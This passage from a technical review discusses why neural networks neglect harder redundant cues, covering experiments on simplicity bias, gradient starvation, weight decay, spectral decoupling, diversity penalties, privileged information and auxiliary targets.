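In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reused Shah and colleagues' original two-class images. Yunis says that networks can be made to "pay attention" to the photographs by treating the largest components of their weights as their most important features. This does not show that ordinary networks attend to the photographs.

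Yunis trained a fully connected network with four layers in the usual way, then swapped the digits between classes while leaving the labels unchanged. The error rose to nearly 100%, whereas swapping the photographs instead made no difference. A standard technique called singular value decomposition separates a layer's table of weights into components ordered by size, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input. The two largest components in the first layer responded to the digit and only a little to the photograph. By both measures, the ordinary network ignored the photographs, as Shah and colleagues had found.

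After each round of training, Yunis recorded the patterns belonging to the three largest components in every layer except the last. He then trained a new network that could not use any of the patterns recorded so far, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds. Networks from late rounds did use the photographs, since swapping them caused errors on more than 60% of images. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, because the photographs are harder to classify.

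These results measure which cues a network uses, and they show that it will use the photographs once it can no longer read the digits easily. This resembles Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learned the slabs when the linear coordinate was absent. The method does have a practical advantage, though, because nobody needs to identify the easy cue in advance. Increasing the share of each training step that goes to weaker patterns, as the Muon optimiser does, was not enough on its own to make the networks use the photographs.

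Yunis tested encoding separately with a linear probe that read the middle layers of five networks together. The probe distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 points) in late ones. The 65.1% is hard to interpret without results for untrained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues' probe reached 61.4% on a network trained only on digits. This suggests that features learned for digits could account for much of the 65.1%, although the two studies used different types of network.

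The method did not work on larger image classifiers. A set of networks trained with earlier patterns blocked was about as useful for a new task as a set trained from different random weights. Yunis suspects that the later networks satisfied the restriction by learning the same features in a different arrangement.

### Harder cues that settle what the easy cue leaves open

A network may use a complex cue for only some of its decisions. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, joined digits to photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and trained a network to name the object. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore narrowed the answer to two possibilities, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

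On test images that broke this pattern, the network worked like a decision tree. When the digit had been paired with cars and cats in training, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. It classified 99% of the dogs with this digit as cats. The network had used the photograph to tell animals from vehicles, and then the digit to choose which animal to predict.

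Du then set the digit equal to the label, so that the digit alone was sufficient. The networks gave the answer indicated by the digit 99.2% of the time and largely ignored the photographs. They thus kept using the complex cue when the simple one left errors to correct, as both the shortest-rule explanation and gradient starvation predict. This experiment is consistent with the neglect of redundant cues, but it also shows that a network can use part of the information in a photograph and neglect the rest.

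Retraining the last layer on test-like images gives some idea of whether the earlier layers still encoded the neglected part.

| Network | Correct object | Correct broad group (animal or vehicle) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| With last layer retrained | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

Among the images that each network put in the correct broad group, the original network identified the right object about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. Retraining raised this to about 70%, compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. The earlier layers therefore held only about half of the usable information about distinctions that could be made from the digit alone. Because there was no untrained baseline, even that half may include features the network would have had without training.

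### Two solutions in one network

The most direct challenge to the claim that networks completely ignore the other cues comes from networks that appear to contain two solutions at once. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 research post, argues that training favours whatever reduces the loss soonest, even if the result is a collection of partial solutions instead of one simple rule. Suppose one solution needs 20 settings to be right at the same time, and another consists of two parts that need ten each. If each setting has two options, a blind search has about a million combinations to try for the first solution, but only about 1,000 for each part of the second, provided that each part reduces the loss by itself.

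The researchers trained a network to assign one of ten labels to images. Each image combined a handwritten digit with an artificial pattern, and both indicated the correct label. The researchers chose patterns about as complex to learn as the digits, measuring complexity by how many independent directions of change in the weights affect the loss. The network learned to read both at similar speeds.

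They then shifted the trained weights in a direction that disabled the network's response to the patterns. Its loss on digits barely changed, so the two abilities were at least partly separate. Its loss on the combined images rose about a tenth as much as its loss on patterns alone. The researchers were surprised that it rose at all, because they had expected that removing a redundant ability would not increase the loss.

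Their explanation is that neither solution was perfect. Suppose that each cue determines the label for 90% of images and leaves the network guessing among ten labels on the other 10%, and that the two cues fail independently. The average loss with one cue is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. With both cues, the network has to guess on only 1% of images, and the loss falls to about 0.023. Each cue corrected errors that the other left, so the network could lower its loss by learning both.

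This case is therefore closer to Du's experiment than to one with two perfect cues. The post predicts parallel solutions only when they are similarly complex, and even that may not be enough. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, 50 slab coordinates were equally complex, and chance determined which ones the networks used. A related post, *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, treats it as an open question whether useful networks generally learn several solutions that researchers can find and adjust separately.

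### Results that conflict with complete neglect

Three of these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a network learns nothing about a redundant cue. Networks encoded the difference between sevens and nines better than networks trained only on the other digits. The bird classifier responded correctly to birds that had been redundant in every training picture. The ten-class network identified half of the photographs when no digit was present.

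In all three cases, something made the harder cue easier to learn. Sevens and nines are made of strokes like those in the other digits, the bird classifier had already been trained on many photographs, and a separate network handled only the photographs in the ten-class images. When a single network had to learn cars and trucks from random weights alongside an easy digit, neither Kirichenko and colleagues' baseline nor Yunis's swaps rule out that it ignored the cars and trucks completely. A network can learn a redundant cue, as the opposing view holds, but the evidence that it does weakens as the gap in difficulty between the cues grows.

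A better experiment would probe for the photograph in networks that start from the same random weights but differ in their training:

- untrained networks
- networks trained with informative digits and shuffled photographs
- networks trained with both halves informative
- networks trained with shuffled digits and informative photographs

The test images would pair digits and photographs at random. The main comparison would be between networks trained on images where both the digit and the photograph predict the label and networks trained with the photographs shuffled. Both groups train on the same kinds of image and can use the digit. If the first group encodes the photographs better, it must have learned them because they predicted the label, even though the digit was enough. The shortest-rule explanation predicts no difference between the groups. Gradient starvation predicts a small one,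 because the photographs supply a learning signal until learning the digit has removed most of the error.

To test whether the network uses the photograph as well as encoding it, researchers could delete the information about the photograph from the activations and measure how much the raw scores change, once with the digit present and once with it removed. If the scores changed only when the digit was missing, the network would be using the photograph as a fallback. If they changed in neither case, even though a probe could decode the photograph, the cue would probably be encoded but unused.

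## Whether regularisation causes the neglect or cures it

Weight decay can make a network split its reliance between two redundant cues or ignore one of them, depending on how many layers the network has and whether the cues pass through the same hidden units.

### How depth changes the effect of weight decay

Suppose cues A and B always agree and are equally strong, and their weights must sum to 1. With one layer, the weight decay penalty is 1 for using A alone and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split, so weight decay favours using both cues, as in the earlier two-weight network.

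Now suppose that each cue has its own path through several layers, with one weight per layer. For a given effective weight (the product of the weights in the path), the sum of squares is smallest when they are all the same size. In a path with L layers and an effective weight of w, each weight is then w^(1/L), so

penalty for one path = L × w^(2/L)

With two layers, the penalty for a cue with effective weight w is 2w, so if the two cues' weights sum to 1, the total penalty is 2 however the weight is split. With three layers, the penalty is 3 for a single cue and 2 × 3 × 0.5^(2/3), or about 3.78, for an even split, so weight decay favours using a single cue.

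| Layers | One cue | Even split, separate paths | Even split, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 3.36 |

The last column is for a fully connected linear network with one output. Both cues can pass through the same hidden units, so the later weights count only once in the penalty. The formula is the same, with w replaced by √(a² + b²), where a and b are the effective weights on the two cues. This square root is 1 for a single cue and 0.71 for an even split, so using both cues gives a smaller penalty at every depth.

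When each cue has its own path through the network, two layers are enough for regularisation to exclude a weaker cue. Suppose that cue A has a strength of 1 and cue B a strength of 0.5, and that the network needs a score of 1. With one layer, weights of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B give the smallest penalty, 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone. With two layers, the smallest penalty for a score of 1 is 2 through A alone and 4 through B alone. Moving any part of the score from A to B raises the penalty, so the network with the smallest penalty uses only A.

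Real networks fall between these two designs because their hidden units can respond to several cues or specialise in one. A harder cue may also resemble a weaker one. For example, a network probably needs more total weight to get the same score from a slab coordinate than from a linear one, because it needs extra hidden units to follow the slab's bands.

### Weight decay and a head start

Weight decay also changes what happens to a cue after gradient starvation has slowed its learning. Suppose that it shrinks every weight at a constant rate r. In the two-layer example with separate paths, the weights on a path grow at a rate of

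signal × strength of the cue − r

A's weights stop growing when the signal has fallen to r. At that point B's growth rate is 0.5r − r, which is negative, so B's weights shrink towards zero. Without weight decay, they would have stayed at a small value.

The same formula shows that weight decay can remove the advantage of a head start. If the network learns B first, B's weights settle when the signal is 2r. If A then appears, its weights grow at a rate of 2r − r, and A eventually replaces B, whereas without weight decay B would have blocked A.

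With three layers, B can keep its advantage, because the growth of each weight now depends on the product of the other two weights in its path. If A's three weights all start at 0.1, their growth rate is 2r × 0.1 − r, which is negative, so A's path disappears even though A is the stronger cue. Weight decay can therefore make the result of training depend less on the order in which cues are learned in one network and more in another.

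### Trials of weight decay and dropout

In most experiments on data with one easy cue and several harder ones, common regularisers made no difference. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a linear coordinate and seven-slab coordinates. They combined weight decay of up to 0.01 with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, at rates of up to 10%. In every combination, the score fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the linear coordinate and stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled the slab coordinates.

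In *Gradient Starvation*, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation also failed to restore the curved boundary between the two crescents. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples.

Dropout would encourage a network to use both cues if it removed whole cues. Suppose it removes A and B independently, each half the time. A network that uses only A guesses on half the examples and scores 75%. One that can use either cue guesses on only a quarter and scores 87.5%, so B is no longer redundant during training.

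But dropout normally removes individual units, and a network may have many units for the same cue. In the network that Addepalli and colleagues studied, 26 of the 32 inputs to the last layer closely followed colour. If dropout removed each with probability one half, it would remove all 26 on only about one step in 67 million. Dropping raw inputs would not help with the slab data either, because every input there was a mixture of all the coordinates.

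When the linear coordinate was uninformative on 10% of examples, stronger weight decay stopped the networks from memorising those examples but did not make them learn the slabs. With weight decay above 0.0005, training and test accuracy were both still 95% after 10 million training steps, so Shah and colleagues kept it at or below that value in their main search for good training settings.

This result is evidence against the suggestion that the networks failed to learn the slabs only because memorisation removed the training signal, since the remaining errors still supplied one. It doesn't rule the suggestion out, because strong weight decay may also have too heavily penalised the weights needed to use the slabs. Shah and colleagues showed that networks could learn from the slabs alone with weight decay of 0.0005, but did not report the same test at higher values.

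### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging several networks does not help when they all depend on the same cue, as Shah and colleagues found with the noisy linear coordinate. They also tried adversarial training, in which the training examples include small changes calculated to cause errors. A small change in one cue can mislead a network that depends on it alone, so we might expect this training to make the network use more cues.

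The test data had ten five-slab coordinates and ten seven-slab coordinates. The gaps between slabs were wider in the seven-slab coordinates, so it took a larger change to move a point from one slab to another. The best possible classifier using only the five-slab coordinates could withstand changes of size up to 0.30, while the best one using all 20 coordinates could withstand changes up to 0.62.

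Networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer reached 100% accuracy against changes of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab coordinates. Shuffling all the seven-slab coordinates had no effect. When the changes were 0.30 or larger, the networks needed the harder cues as well, but training failed and accuracy was 50%. Wider networks did no better. Adversarial training therefore made the networks rely on more cues of equal difficulty, but did not make them use harder ones.

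### Penalising scores instead of weights

*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores:

loss = logistic loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared scores)

Under the logistic loss alone, raising the score of a correctly classified example always lowers the loss. With a penalty of strength λ, the best score m for each example satisfies 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, which gives about 3.4 when λ is 0.01. If a linearised network is flexible enough to set each training score separately, the best solution gives every example the same score in favour of its correct label.

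This can make a second cue useful even when the first is enough to classify every example correctly. Suppose, measured in the direction of the correct label, A is 3 and B is 0.5 on some examples, while A is 2 and B is 1 on the others. A one-layer network that used only A would score the two groups differently. The table shows how much of the score comes from A under each penalty, assuming weight decay is very weak.

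| Penalty | Weights on A and B | A's share when A = 3, B = 0.5 | A's share when A = 2, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | In the ratio 2 to 1 | 92% | 80% |
| Spectral decoupling | In the ratio 1 to 2 | 75% | 50% |

But if A and B are always both +1 or both −1, spectral decoupling gives the network no reason to use both, because the penalty depends only on the score and not on how much each cue contributes to it. A network with enough hidden units may also be able to equalise its scores by adjusting its response to A alone.

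In the crescent experiment, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. The researchers also tried it on coloured digits, training networks to tell digits below 5 from the others. Colour matched the label on 90% of images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network using only the shape of the digit could reach at most 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

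When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, the networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both were still following the misleading colour. The penalised network was less confident when it had only colour, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh colour in ordinary test images. This is good evidence that one network can use both cues, but shape was not redundant here, because colour was wrong on 15% of training images and shape could correct those errors.

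The comparison also favours spectral decoupling because the researchers chose the training settings using the test data, where colour usually indicated the wrong answer. They acknowledge that developers generally can't do this, and present the result as a test of whether the penalty can control what a network learns.

### Training a collection of different networks

Yunis trained networks one after another, but Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many at once and penalise them for being similar. The penalty compares the networks' input gradients, which show how much each part of the input affects the score for the network's answer. For each training example and each pair of networks, the method multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results.

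In the two-cue example, the penalty is 9 if both networks have weights of (3, 0), 5 if both have weights of (2, 1), and zero if one has weights of (3, 0) and the other (0, 3). The method therefore pushes different networks to use different cues, but does little to make any one network combine them.

The team tested this on images with four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four parts indicated the label in training. In each test image, only one part indicated the label, and the other three were randomised. For each method, the team trained 32 networks and reported the best accuracy on each kind of test image.

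| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Only this part informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Spectral decoupling made no difference, possibly because these networks could give every image a similar score from the digit alone. Dropout helped very little, even at a rate of 50%. Only the diversity penalty produced networks that clearly used the harder parts, and each network usually did well on only one kind of test image.

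The advantage was smaller on photographs of six activities. The training photographs usually showed each activity in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs showed it elsewhere, such as on ice. Averaging 64 ordinary networks gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for 64 networks trained with the diversity penalty. Spectral decoupling did almost as well here, at 65.2%.

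Reporting the best network on each test set exaggerates what a developer could achieve, because the developer has to choose a network without seeing the test answers. Teney and colleagues checked for this by choosing the network that did best on art paintings, then testing it on a separate collection of photographs. It scored 79.7 out of 100 at detecting horses and people, compared with 74.6 for the best network trained without the penalty. The choice therefore carried over to new data, but making it required labelled paintings unlike anything in the training set.

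### Weight decay among networks that compute the same function

In the calculations for separate paths, weight decay makes all the weights in a path the same size. An effective weight of 1 could come from 1 × 1 or from 2 × 0.5, but the first has a penalty of 2 and the second 4.25. A study from October 2026 finds that weight decay is only one of the influences on which of these equivalent networks training produces.

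In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small linear networks to return their input unchanged, using noisy target outputs. Each layer adds a learned change to its input, so the simplest solution is to set all the weights to zero. But the first layer could also stretch or rotate the input and the second undo it, and infinitely many such pairs of layers give exactly the same outputs.

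Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly reached particular solutions, even without weight decay. The researchers argue that its finite step size and the variation between batches act approximately like an extra penalty proportional to the average squared size of the gradient. In a network with one input number and two layers that multiply by p and q, every solution has pq = 1, and the penalty is proportional to p² + q². The penalty is smallest when p and q are both 1 or both −1, so in this case the randomness of training balances the layers just as weight decay would.

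With 16 input numbers, the result depended on the noise in the targets.

| Noise in the targets | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | First layer rotates or reflects the input, and second reverses this | Weights close to zero |
| Larger in some directions | First layer stretches noisier directions, and second reverses this | Less stretching, but weights not zero |

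For example, if the noise variance in one direction is four times the average, the theory predicts that the first layer will stretch that direction by a factor of about 1.41, the fourth root of 4. Weight decay moves the factor towards 1, but no finite strength makes it reach 1.

The researchers then replaced each table of weights with the product of two tables. This doesn't change which functions the network can compute, but the weights collapsed to zero even without weight decay. As with the two cues, the effect of a penalty depends on how the network builds its function from its weights. Arditi and colleagues also saw this collapse in some networks with ReLU units, but their theory covers only linear networks, and its predictions were less accurate for some combinations of input and noise patterns.

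All the solutions in this study respond identically to every input, so the choice between them does not affect which cues a network uses. The study is still relevant because the training steps themselves act as a kind of regularisation, even without weight decay. Comparing networks trained with and without weight decay therefore does not isolate the effect of regularisation as a whole.

### Duplicated neurons

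Regularisation can also produce redundant neurons. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. When the layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. This happened only if the network was regularised and had no training errors.

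Doimo detected the duplication by selecting neurons at random and testing how well they classified images without the others. A selection larger than the width a network needs to fit its training data could fit all the training examples by itself. Adding more neurons then reduced the test error at about the rate expected from averaging out independent noise, where quadrupling the number of neurons halves the remaining noise.

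Weight decay in the last layer would encourage the network to use such copies, because splitting the weight between them lowers the penalty. Averaging the copies also reduces noise.

Having several neurons that respond to cue A doesn't protect a network against losing A. Suppose that ten neurons respond to A and none to B. The network may still get every answer right after five of them are deleted, but shuffling A changes all ten, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If five neurons respond to A and five to B, the network can answer correctly when either cue is missing.

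Addepalli and colleagues showed that the last layer favours cues with many copies, so duplicated neurons can even increase the neglect if regularisation produces more copies of the easy cue than of the hard one. Doimo's results do not show whether this happens, because they concern how many neurons carry the same information, not which cues those neurons respond to.

### The cost in accuracy

Among the penalties discussed here, only spectral decoupling clearly made a single network rely more on a harder cue. It did so in tasks where the harder cue could correct errors left by the easy one, but not on the four-part images, where every cue was sufficient. It also reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied widely.

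| Task and test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, all faces | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, least accurate group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Coloured digits, training data | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Coloured digits, colour usually misleading | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to cause errors | 30.1% | 67.7% |

In the hair-colour task, the network had to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and very few of the blond people in the training data were men. A more elaborate version of the penalty, with four adjustable settings, more than doubled accuracy on the worst-performing group but lowered overall accuracy by three percentage points.

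Accuracy fell much more on the coloured digits. A rule using only colour would have scored 85% on the training data, so a network that scored 70% gave up accuracy it could have kept if colour had remained reliable. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether the easy cue will still predict the label when the network is used, and the penalty provides no way to tell.

Weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation barely changed test accuracy on the noisy slab data. With the diversity penalty, the best accuracy on digits fell from 99.7% to 95.6%, and the developer still had to choose between networks that fit the training data in different ways. That choice requires information the training data do not contain, such as a few labelled examples on which the cues disagree.

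## When extra supervision improves generalisation and when it is ignored

Regularisation adds no information about the answers, so it provides no evidence about which of two sufficient cues a network should use. Extra supervision can add such information, but its effect depends on whether it comes as further examples, an extra input or an extra target.

### Examples on which the rules disagree

An extra example rules out a rule only if the rule gets that example wrong. In the two-group study, S5 and A5×Z2 agree on 7,920 pairs, so a researcher who started with half of those pairs and then added the other half would still have data that fitted both operations. Adding any one of the other 6,480 pairs, labelled according to S5, would rule out A5×Z2.

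A single example of this kind may not change what the network learns, because the network can memorise it. The description-length formula gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. In the earlier illustration, rule A took 20 bits to state and rule B took 60. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 examples on which A and B agree, and a developer adds k examples on which they conflict, all labelled according to B. Correcting A's errors then takes k × log₂(N/k) + 1,000 × log₂(N/1,000) bits, where N is the new total, 1,000 + k.

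| Conflicting examples added | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| 1 | 31.4 bits | 60 bits |
| 4 | 57.6 bits | 60 bits |
| 5 | 65.5 bits | 60 bits |
| 10 | 100.9 bits | 60 bits |

By this estimate, five conflicting examples among a thousand are enough to make B the shorter rule. Real networks may need far more, since those trained by Shah and colleagues memorised most of the exceptions to the linear rule instead of learning the slabs.

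Developers can also give more weight to informative examples they already have. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number depends on the ones before it. Suppose each number is the remainder when the sum of the previous three is divided by 127. A sequence that begins 1, 2, 3 continues 6, 11, 20. From the fifth number on, doubling the previous number and subtracting the one four places back gives the same remainder. This shortcut combines two numbers instead of three, but it cannot predict the fourth number because there is no number four places before it.

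The number of predictions the shortcut missed depended on the rule that generated the sequences. When it missed only one or three, the transformers readily learned the shortcut but struggled with the original rule. When it missed five or seven, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. When it missed nine or 13, they tended to learn the original rule directly. This fits the idea that having more examples that distinguish the original rule from the shortcut favours the original rule, although a shortcut that misses more predictions also depends on information from further back in the sequence, which may make it harder to learn.

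Chen and colleagues then multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40, without changing the sequences. The transformers no longer went through a phase of using the shortcut, and their accuracy at each position was consistent with the original rule. They took longer to become accurate on later numbers, where the shortcut would have been easier.

### Data from a second rule

Extra examples can also come from a different rule. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used two rules that each compute a number from the previous two. Every sequence followed one of the rules, and the transformer had to infer which. Each rule has 16,129 possible pairs of starting numbers, and the researchers varied the share used for training.

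| Rule tested | Training data from that rule | Training data from the other rule | Correct on new sequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 30% | None | Yes |
| Second | 30% | 5% | No |
| First | 30% | None | No |
| First | 30% | 50% | Yes |

About 800 sequences from the other rule stopped the transformer from generalising, while about 8,000 enabled it to generalise when it otherwise could not. The table compares different rules, but the researchers also held one rule's data constant and increased the other's. Across four seeds, generalisation again did not steadily rise or fall.

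One possible explanation is that a few hundred sequences are easier to memorise than to predict with a second rule, and that memorising them interferes with learning the first rule. With thousands of sequences, learning both rules may become easier than memorising, and the rules share steps such as finding the remainder after division by 127. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

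The order of the training data also affected how many rules transformers learned. Those trained on several rules at once learned at most four. Introducing the rules one at a time, while keeping the earlier ones in the training data, allowed a two-layer transformer to learn five rules and a four-layer one to learn ten.

Transformers learned several rules more easily when the input named the current one. In a version of the task where the rule could change at every step, a tag before each number identified the rule, and a two-layer transformer learned ten rules. The same transformer learned only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence. The tag was not redundant because nothing else in the input identified the current rule, so the transformer could not reach a low loss without using it.

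### Extra inputs that replace the ordinary input

A redundant extra input is easier to ignore than a rule tag, as the slab experiments showed. But an extra input can also be so easy to use that the network neglects its ordinary input, which is a serious problem if the extra input will not be available after training.

Researchers call such an input privileged information. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers trained on data with many wrong labels. The extra inputs included by-products of the annotation process, such as who labelled the image and how long it took. The researchers also tried artificial inputs to find out which properties of the information mattered.

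They tested several ways of using the extra input, including these two:

- In the two-output method, one output reads the extra input and the other does not. Only the first output's errors train the shared layers, and developers use the second output after training.
- In the averaging method, the whole network trains with the extra input. After training, it averages its answers over many randomly drawn values of that input.

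The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled images from two relabelled versions of CIFAR-10. In training, only 35.4% of the CIFAR-10H labels and 59.8% of the CIFAR-10N labels were correct. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Extra input in training | CIFAR-10H, two outputs | CIFAR-10H, averaging | CIFAR-10N, two outputs | CIFAR-10N, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
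| Annotation records | 64.9% | 64.0% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Whether the label is correct | 63.3% | 66.7% | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The training label itself | 38.3% | 29.5% | 48.9% | 22.6% |
| The training label, only if wrong | 67.8% | 74.4% | 89.3% | 92.0% |

A network given the training label as an extra input was much less accurate than one with no extra input. It could fit every label without using the image, so it learned little about images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest this may be a case of gradient starvation.

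In the last row, the same effect was useful. When the extra input revealed only the wrong labels, the network could fit those labels without the image but still had to learn the correct ones from it. This worked better than only indicating which labels were correct, which gave the network no easy way to fit the wrong ones. But a developer who knew which labels were wrong could remove or correct them, so this result is mainly evidence about the mechanism.

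Real annotation records helped on CIFAR-10H, where they described individual images. They made little difference on CIFAR-10N, where they were averaged over batches of images and so did little to show which labels were wrong.

### The same information as an input or a target

An extra feature that is too noisy to help as an input may still help as a target. Caruana and de Sa compared the two uses in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996). Their networks had to compute a smooth function of A + B, where A and B were random numbers between −5 and 5. The networks received each number as a ten-digit binary code, so the hard part was decoding it. The extra feature was the same function applied to A − B.

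The researchers trained small networks on 50 examples and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Use of the extra information | Average test error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0648 |
| Extra input | 0.0647 |
| Extra target | 0.0631 |

Adding A − B as an input made no significant difference. It has almost no correlation with A + B, so it doesn't help the network at first. Because A + B = (A − B) + 2B, the network would in principle need to decode only B, but it can't benefit until it has done so. Using A − B as a target helps from the start, because the hidden units must decode both numbers to predict it, and the main answer depends on the same decoding.

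In another experiment, the extra information was A and B themselves, with added noise. When the noise was low, they were more useful as inputs because the network could skip the decoding. As the noise increased, they became more useful as targets than as inputs. Very noisy inputs made networks less accurate than those given no extra information, but noisy targets never did.

Caruana and de Sa give two reasons why noisy inputs do harm. The network passes some of the noise on to its output, and the noisy inputs also account for part of the training signal, leaving less to drive learning about the binary codes. The second reason resembles gradient starvation, which was described later. A noisy target does less harm because the network tends to learn a smooth function that averages out the noise, and because the target isn't needed after training.

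In tiny networks with very little data, the extra target reduced the error only slightly, by about 2.5% in the first experiment and by more than 5% in parts of the second. However, the researchers had seen the same pattern when predicting the risk of pneumonia, where some laboratory results would not be available for future patients. Using those results as extra targets worked better than predicting them and using the predictions as extra inputs.

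### A theory of extra targets

In Caruana and de Sa's networks, the extra target helped because both answers needed the same hidden units. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, calculate the size of this benefit in a simple case. A "teacher" network with fixed weights generates the correct answers, and a "student" network of the same size learns to reproduce them. Each has one hidden layer and two outputs:

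main answer = sum of v_j × g(h_j)

extra answer = sum of u_j × g(h_j)

Here h_j is the total input to hidden unit j and g is the activation function. The weights v and u connect the hidden units to the two outputs. In the main analysis, v and u already have the teacher's values, so the student only has to learn the weights into the hidden units. Every training step uses a new random example, and both labels contain random noise. The student minimises

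loss = main loss + β × extra loss

where β is the weight on the extra target and each loss is half the squared error.

The teacher's weights minimise both losses, so the extra target leaves the best solution unchanged but affects how closely the student approaches it. Even after long training, each noisy label moves the student's weights slightly away from their best values. For a small learning rate μ and noise with variance σ², the remaining error without an extra target is proportional to μσ².

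When g is linear and v and u have the same overall size, the extra target multiplies this error by

1 − ρ² × β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

where ρ is the correlation between v and u. It is 1 if the main and extra answers are the same function, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the error as a percentage of the error without an extra target.

| Weight on extra target (β) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
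| 0.1 | 100% | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.414 | 100% | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 116.7% | 166.7% |

An unrelated extra target does not change the error at any weight. For a related one, the best weight is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, however closely the targets are related. The largest possible reduction in error is about 17%. The benefit disappears when the two targets have equal weight, and the error rises when the extra target has more weight than the main one.

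The case of identical targets explains this pattern. The student has two labels for the same answer, each with its own noise, so it can average them. With equal weights, averaging halves the noise variance, but adding the second loss also doubles the size of each training step. The error depends on the step size multiplied by the noise variance, so the two effects cancel. With a weight of 0.414 on the second loss, the reduction in noise outweighs the increase in step size.

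The benefit therefore depends on how a developer sets the weights. Suppose the main loss has a weight of 1 − β instead of 1, so that the weights add up to 1. At β = 0.5, the main error falls by half, even if the extra target is unrelated. In that case the extra target has contributed nothing, because halving the main loss's weight is the same as halving its learning rate. If the two targets are identical, the error also falls by half, but the student learns as fast as it did with the full learning rate. So an experiment that shifts weight from the main loss to an extra target needs a control with the same reduced weight on the main loss and no extra target.

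The best weight also depends on the noise in the extra target. If the standard deviation of that noise is δ times that of the noise in the main target, the best weight is √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1.

| Noise in extra target, relative to main target | Best weight | Reduction in error if ρ = 1 | Harmful if the weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.24 | 38% | 4 |
| Equal | 0.41 | 17% | 1 |
| Double | 0.12 | 6% | 0.25 |

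In the linear case, even a very noisy target helps slightly if it is related to the main one and has a low enough weight. Two extra targets that are unrelated to each other, but equally related to the main one, reduce the error twice as much as either alone. When all the targets are equally noisy, the reduction still cannot exceed 17%, because two such targets can each have a correlation of at most about 0.71 with the main one.

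For non-linear networks, Milanesio and colleagues derive an equation that balances two influences on the student's weights: the pull towards the best solution and the random movement caused by noisy labels. It has to be solved numerically, but it gives one simple relationship for any activation function:

main error + β × extra error = (1 + β²) × main error without the extra target

With equal weights, the main and extra errors are the same, so the main error is again unchanged. Simulations with ReLU and another common type of unit agreed closely with the theory at a learning rate of 0.01, but the theory becomes less accurate as the learning rate approaches 1.

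An extra target may help much more by making the student more likely to reach the best solution. Milanesio and colleagues tested 30 teachers, each with 30 sets of starting weights, by solving the equations that describe training in very large networks. With an extra target, 825 of the 900 runs reached the error that the theory predicts, compared with 457 without one. Only six runs succeeded without the extra target but failed with it. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and their theory does not explain the difference.

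The theory does not cover the choice between sufficient cues, because the student trains on unlimited data in which every part of the input varies independently, and such data are not underspecified. The theory therefore shows that an extra target can make a network's answers more precise, but not that the target can change which cue the network uses.

### When an extra target leaves the main answer unchanged

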